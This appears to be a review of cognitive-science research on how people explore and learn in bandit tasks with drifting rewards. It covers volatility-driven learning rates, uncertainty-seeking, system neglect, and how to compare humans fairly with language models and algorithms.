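People usually learn faster when rewards change often, but they don't always adjust as much as they should. Their performance depends on how quickly they update their estimates of the rewards and how they use those estimates to choose between arms. Some experiments measure both at once, while others remove the need to explore so that performance depends only on learning.

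### Choosing among drifting arms

Daw and colleagues compared three explanations of how their 14 participants explored the four drifting slot machines: epsilon-greedy, softmax, and softmax with an uncertainty bonus. Under softmax, players choose machines with higher estimated means more often, so they try the second-best machine more often than the worst. Softmax fitted the choices much better than epsilon-greedy, and adding the bonus made practically no difference.

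Participants exploited in 2,646 of 4,161 rounds (64%), by the model's estimates. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' comparison exploited in 77% of rounds, though the two studies may have estimated the means differently. The frontopolar cortex, an area at the front of the brain, was more active in exploratory rounds. Daw and colleagues suggest that people explore by overriding a tendency to exploit, whereas UCB combines reward and information in a single score.

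Speekenbrink and Konstantinidis (2015), in *Uncertainty and Exploration in a Restless Bandit Problem*, reached a different conclusion about uncertainty. They also asked people to choose repeatedly between options whose average rewards changed, and compared several models of the choices. Many participants seemed to consider how likely each option was to be the best. Thompson sampling works on the same principle, which favours uncertain options without adding a separate bonus for uncertainty.

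The four-armed task shows the difference from softmax. Suppose the leading arm's estimated mean is 60 and another arm's is 50. The chance that the other arm is really better is 3–4% if the player has only just tried it, but about 25% if the last try was 50 rounds ago, because the arm has had time to drift. Softmax gives the other arm the same chance of being chosen in both cases, because it depends only on the estimated means.

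### Do people learn faster when rewards are volatile?

The best-known evidence that people adjust comes from *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, 2007). Eighteen people repeatedly chose between a blue and a green rectangle, one of which was correct in each round. The screen showed how many points each colour would earn if correct. In a stable phase of 120 rounds, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 rounds, the odds switched between 80% blue and 80% green every 30 or 40 rounds. Half the participants had the volatile phase first.

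The experiment measures only learning, because exploration has no value in this task. If blue was wrong, the player knows that green was right, so either choice gives the same information.

Participants had higher learning rates in the volatile phase, whichever phase came first. Their average rates were within one standard error of those of an ideal learner, which estimates how often the odds change from the outcomes alone. For about 15 rounds after the first reversal, the ideal learner's estimates don't clearly show whether the odds have changed. After another 25 rounds, its estimate of the new odds is precise, but it also assigns a higher probability to further changes, so it will adjust faster to the next one. The ideal learner predicted people's choices better than a delta rule with a separately fitted learning rate for each person in each phase, even though its own learning rate wasn't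 fitted to anyone's choices.

A volatile phase also contains more surprises, though, and a surprise might speed up learning for a few rounds even if the person knows nothing about volatility. Simoens, Verguts and Braem (2024) tested this in *Learning environment-specific learning rates* by having people switch at random between two casinos, each with two slot machines. In the stable casino, the same machine was better for a whole block and paid off 80% of the time. In the volatile casino, the better machine paid off 90% of the time, but which machine was better changed every 16–24 visits. Nobody told the participants about this difference.

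In the first two experiments, with 36 and 51 people, a model with a separate learning rate for each casino fitted best. The probability that people learned faster in the volatile casino was about 96% in the first experiment and over 99% in the second. People were also more likely to switch machines after a loss in the volatile casino, a result that doesn't depend on any model of learning. Half of all visits to a casino were followed immediately by a visit to the other one, so a brief reaction to surprises can't easily explain these results.

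People therefore seem able to keep two memory lengths at once, while a sliding-window agent with a single τ has to compromise between them. People can also keep treating two settings differently after this stops being useful. In a third experiment, Simoens and colleagues made the two casinos equally volatile without telling participants, and still found a trace of the old difference in learning rates.

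Lloyd, McKay and Furl (2025), in *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments*, found the opposite effect on learning rates. They asked 91 adolescents aged 16–17 and 90 adults to collect apples in two orchards, for seven minutes each. A tree gave fewer apples with every harvest, and moving to a new one took six seconds. In the stable orchard, a new tree gave about 10 apples, then 12% fewer with each further harvest. The volatile orchard switched every 30 choices between a rich period, when new trees started at 13 apples and declined by 6% per harvest, and a poor period, when they started at 7 and declined by 24%.

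Simulations showed that a player should learn faster and choose more randomly in the volatile orchard. Both age groups did choose more randomly there, but their fitted learning rates were lower than in the stable orchard. People who increased their randomness more also collected slightly more apples (a correlation of 0.19).

The lower learning rates are weaker evidence against Behrens and colleagues than they seem. The learning rate in the foraging model controls how people update their estimate of the whole orchard's average yield, rather than their estimate of one arm's value. Lloyd and colleagues also acknowledge that their method recovered some learning rates poorly when they tested it on simulated players. Participants did respond to the changes, since they left trees sooner in rich periods than in poor ones, as they should when a fresh tree is worth more.

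The increase in randomness has more support, as Simoens and colleagues also found it in their volatile casino, alongside faster learning. But "random" here means only that the model can't predict the choice from its own estimates. If a person's strategy becomes harder to model when rewards change, the fit will show more randomness even if the person has a reason for every choice. Lloyd and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely because their simulations also favoured more random choice.

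More anxious participants increased the randomness of their choices less in the volatile orchard and collected slightly fewer apples overall. Anxiety explained only about 4% of the variation in this adjustment and had no detectable effect on how participants adjusted their learning rates. Lloyd and colleagues had predicted an effect on learning rates before looking at the data and examined randomness afterwards, so the result needs replication.

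### Do people seek out uncertain arms?

How people adjust depends on the task. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks*, gave 236 people three different bandits, and 175 of them repeated all three six weeks later. One was the four-armed drifting task with 200 rounds. Another was the Horizon task, in which each game begins with four forced choices, followed by either one free choice or six. Information is useful only if the player has choices left, so a player who explores on purpose should pick the less familiar arm more often when six choices remain.

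| Task | Directed exploration, first session | Six weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon task | 0.81 | 1.18 |
| Two arms, with or without drift | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Four drifting arms | −0.41 | −0.47 |

Each task has its own model, so we can compare the sign of the uncertainty bonus across tasks but not its size. People sought out uncertain arms in the first two tasks and avoided them in the third. If the bonus works as in Zhang and colleagues' choice model, 10 extra points of uncertainty made an arm seem about 4 points worse, so people chose it roughly half as often as an equally good arm they knew better. This aversion is still much weaker than in language models, where the smallest penalty under the same kind of model was 25 points.

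A habit of repeating choices could explain part of this, because Witte and colleagues' model for the four-armed task had no term for repetition. Leaving that term out also lowered the model's estimate of people's bonus in Zhang and colleagues' data.

There is good evidence that people tend to repeat choices regardless of reward. In *Social aloofness is associated with non-social explore-exploit decisions* (Knep, Yan and colleagues, 2025), 1,001 people played 300 rounds with three drifting arms. In each round, every arm's payoff probability had a two-thirds chance of moving by 0.2, so a result from ten rounds earlier was nearly useless. People therefore had little reason to stay with an arm because of its record, yet a model that included this tendency fitted their choices better than one without it.

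Repetition may not be the whole explanation, since Zhang and colleagues' estimate was slightly above zero even without a repetition term. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2012) propose that people may try an unknown option because it could be better, but may also avoid it because it could be dangerous. The balance could easily differ between a short game with two arms and a long one with four.

These estimates are also not very reliable as measures of individual people. Directed exploration in the four-armed task had a reliability of 0.51 after six weeks, where 1 means that participants keep exactly the same relative positions. How often a person switched arms, which can be measured without a model, was more stable in every task. How much someone seeks out uncertain arms in the Horizon task also predicts very little about what they will do with four drifting arms, with a correlation below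 0.2.

### Reacting too little and too much

People can adapt slowly in a bandit because they learn poorly or because they have too few trials. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, removed the second cause by showing people all the evidence and asking only what they concluded from it.

In their first experiment, 40 people watched a computer draw red and blue balls. It began with an urn of mostly red balls, and before each of ten draws it could switch permanently to an urn of mostly blue ones. After each draw, participants stated the probability that the switch had happened. The screen displayed the chance of a switch, from 2% to 20% per draw, and the mix in each urn, from 60:40 to 90:10. Participants therefore had all the information needed to calculate the right answer.

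Massey and Wu found that people respond mainly to the balls they see and too little to the system that produces them. They call this system neglect. They fitted a model that shows which chance of a switch would best explain people's answers:

| True chance of a switch per draw | Chance implied by people's answers |
|---|---|
| 2% | 3.4% |
| 5% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 7.1% |
| 20% | 10% |

The true chance increases tenfold from top to bottom, but the implied chance only triples. People also underreacted to differences in the quality of the evidence. With 60:40 urns, a blue ball is 1.5 times as likely to come from the blue urn as from the red one, but people treated it as about 2.1 times as likely. With 90:10 urns, it is 9 times as likely, but people treated it as about 5.5 times as likely.

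Suppose the first ball is blue. With a 20% chance of a switch and 90:10 urns, the probability that the switch has happened is 69%, but the fitted model predicts that people will say 38%. With a 2% chance and 60:40 urns, the correct answer is 3%, and the model predicts 7%. The same neglect therefore makes people under-react when change is likely and signals are clear, and over-react when change is rare and signals are noisy.

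The over-reaction is relative, however. Massey and Wu also compared each change in a person's answer with the change that probability theory required, given their previous answer. By this measure, people reacted too little to blue balls in 11 of the 12 conditions. On average, a blue ball should have raised their answer by about 16 percentage points but raised it by only 8. Under-reaction was greatest where change was most likely and signals were clearest, as system neglect predicts.

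For bandits, this suggests that people will stay too long with a declining arm if arms change often and rewards have little noise. The four-armed drifting task fits this description because its drift is large relative to its noise. People should be more likely to abandon a good arm after a few bad rewards if arms rarely change and rewards are noisy.

System neglect seems to conflict with Behrens and colleagues' finding that people adjust almost perfectly to volatility, but the two tasks differed. Behrens and colleagues' participants experienced the chance of change over more than a hundred rounds, while Massey and Wu's read it as a percentage that was different in each ten-draw game. Perhaps people absorb a rate of change more easily by experiencing it than by reading it. Behrens and colleagues also compared only two levels of volatility, a less demanding test than Massey and Wu's 12 combinations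 of change and noise.

### Treating fixed rewards as if they could change

People also seem to expect change when reward rates are fixed. Zhang and Yu, in *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning*, compared models of human choices in bandits with fixed rates. The best model combined a "forgetful" learner, which gives less weight to older rewards, with a choice rule that has a short planning horizon. Forgetting is a mistake in these bandits because old rewards are as informative as new ones.

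Wrongly assuming that rewards change may also help to explain why people underestimate them. In *Why so gloomy?* (2018), people played a bandit with fixed rewards and afterwards underestimated the average reward rate. Simulations in the same paper suggest that such pessimism can increase earnings for a player who wrongly assumes that rates change and chooses partly at random. Low expectations of the other arms probably keep such a player, who discounts old results, from leaving a good arm too readily.

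Navarro and Newell (2014), in *Information versus reward in a changing world*, suggest that people bring habits from a changing world into tasks where nothing changes. In each round of their "observe or bet" task, a player either watches the outcome without earning anything or bets on it without seeing the result. The player should do all the watching first and then only bet if the odds are fixed, but has to go back to watching from time to time if the odds can change.

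Players who assume that rewards change can score lower when rewards stay the same. Suppose one arm gives a reward 60% of the time and another 50%, and the player sees both results in every round, as in Behrens and colleagues' task. By a rough calculation, over 300 rounds with no change, a player who averages all past results loses about 2 points by sometimes ranking the arms wrongly. A player who assumes change and uses a fixed learning rate of 0.1 loses about 8, because recent luck keeps reversing the ranking.

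Now suppose the better arm's rate drops to 20% after 200 rounds. Leaving noise aside, the player who averages everything takes 67 rounds to notice and loses 20 points, while the forgetful player takes three rounds and loses 1. The forgetful player loses 6 more points than the other when nothing changes and 19 fewer after the drop, so forgetting is worthwhile if such a drop happens in more than about a quarter of games. Expecting change is a sensible starting point for people who are used to options that get better or worse.

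Forgetting past rewards can also do too little harm to notice. In Zhang and colleagues' ten-round games with fixed mean rewards, people exploited almost as often as UCB, since they had hardly anything to forget after so few rounds.

### What would make a comparison with algorithms fair?

Researchers often tell human participants that payoffs change, but Zhang and colleagues did not tell their language models. In *How does apathy impact exploration-exploitation decision-making in older patients with neurocognitive disorders?*, the instructions for a four-armed task explained that payoffs would change gradually and independently. Participants in *Increased random exploration in schizophrenia is associated with inflammation* received a similar explanation and then answered three questions to confirm they understood it. A fairer test would have every player, human or not, play both with and without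 such an explanation.

Prior experience should be equal too, although it may matter less than expected. When Witte and colleagues' participants returned to the four-armed task after six weeks, they chose the best arm only about 2 percentage points more often, which could be due to chance. Massey and Wu found that system neglect was strongest in the first quarter of the session but persisted after that, even though participants were told after each game whether and when the urn had switched. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2013) found that practice improved change detection on average, but the improvement was substantial in some of their 12 environments and very small in others.

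All players could practise on the same number of games, with different reward sequences from those in the test. A language model would keep the record of its practice games in the prompt. An algorithm would use its practice games to set its window or discount, so that it too starts the test with some information about how fast rewards change.

A fair comparison also needs an algorithm designed for changing rewards. People's lead over UCB with full history shows only that they adapt better than a rule designed for fixed rewards. A windowed or discounted UCB agent tuned on the practice games would be a stronger baseline, and a Kalman filter given the true drift would show how much reward a well-informed player could earn. The nearest existing comparison is between people and the recurrent networks that Flimm and colleagues trained on drifting arms. People had no advantage over even the smallest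 of those networks.

Memory is harder to equalise between people and language models. People usually see only the latest reward and have to remember the rest, and in the apathy study they had just 1.5 seconds per round to choose. The language models in Zhang and colleagues' study got a complete list of past rewards in every round. Witte and colleagues found that exploration was closely related to working memory, so part of what looks like a human strategy may be the result of limited memory. That limit could help when rewards drift, because forgetting old rewards works much like a sliding window. Researchers could test the effect of memory by showing people the full list too, or by cutting the models' list to the last few rounds.
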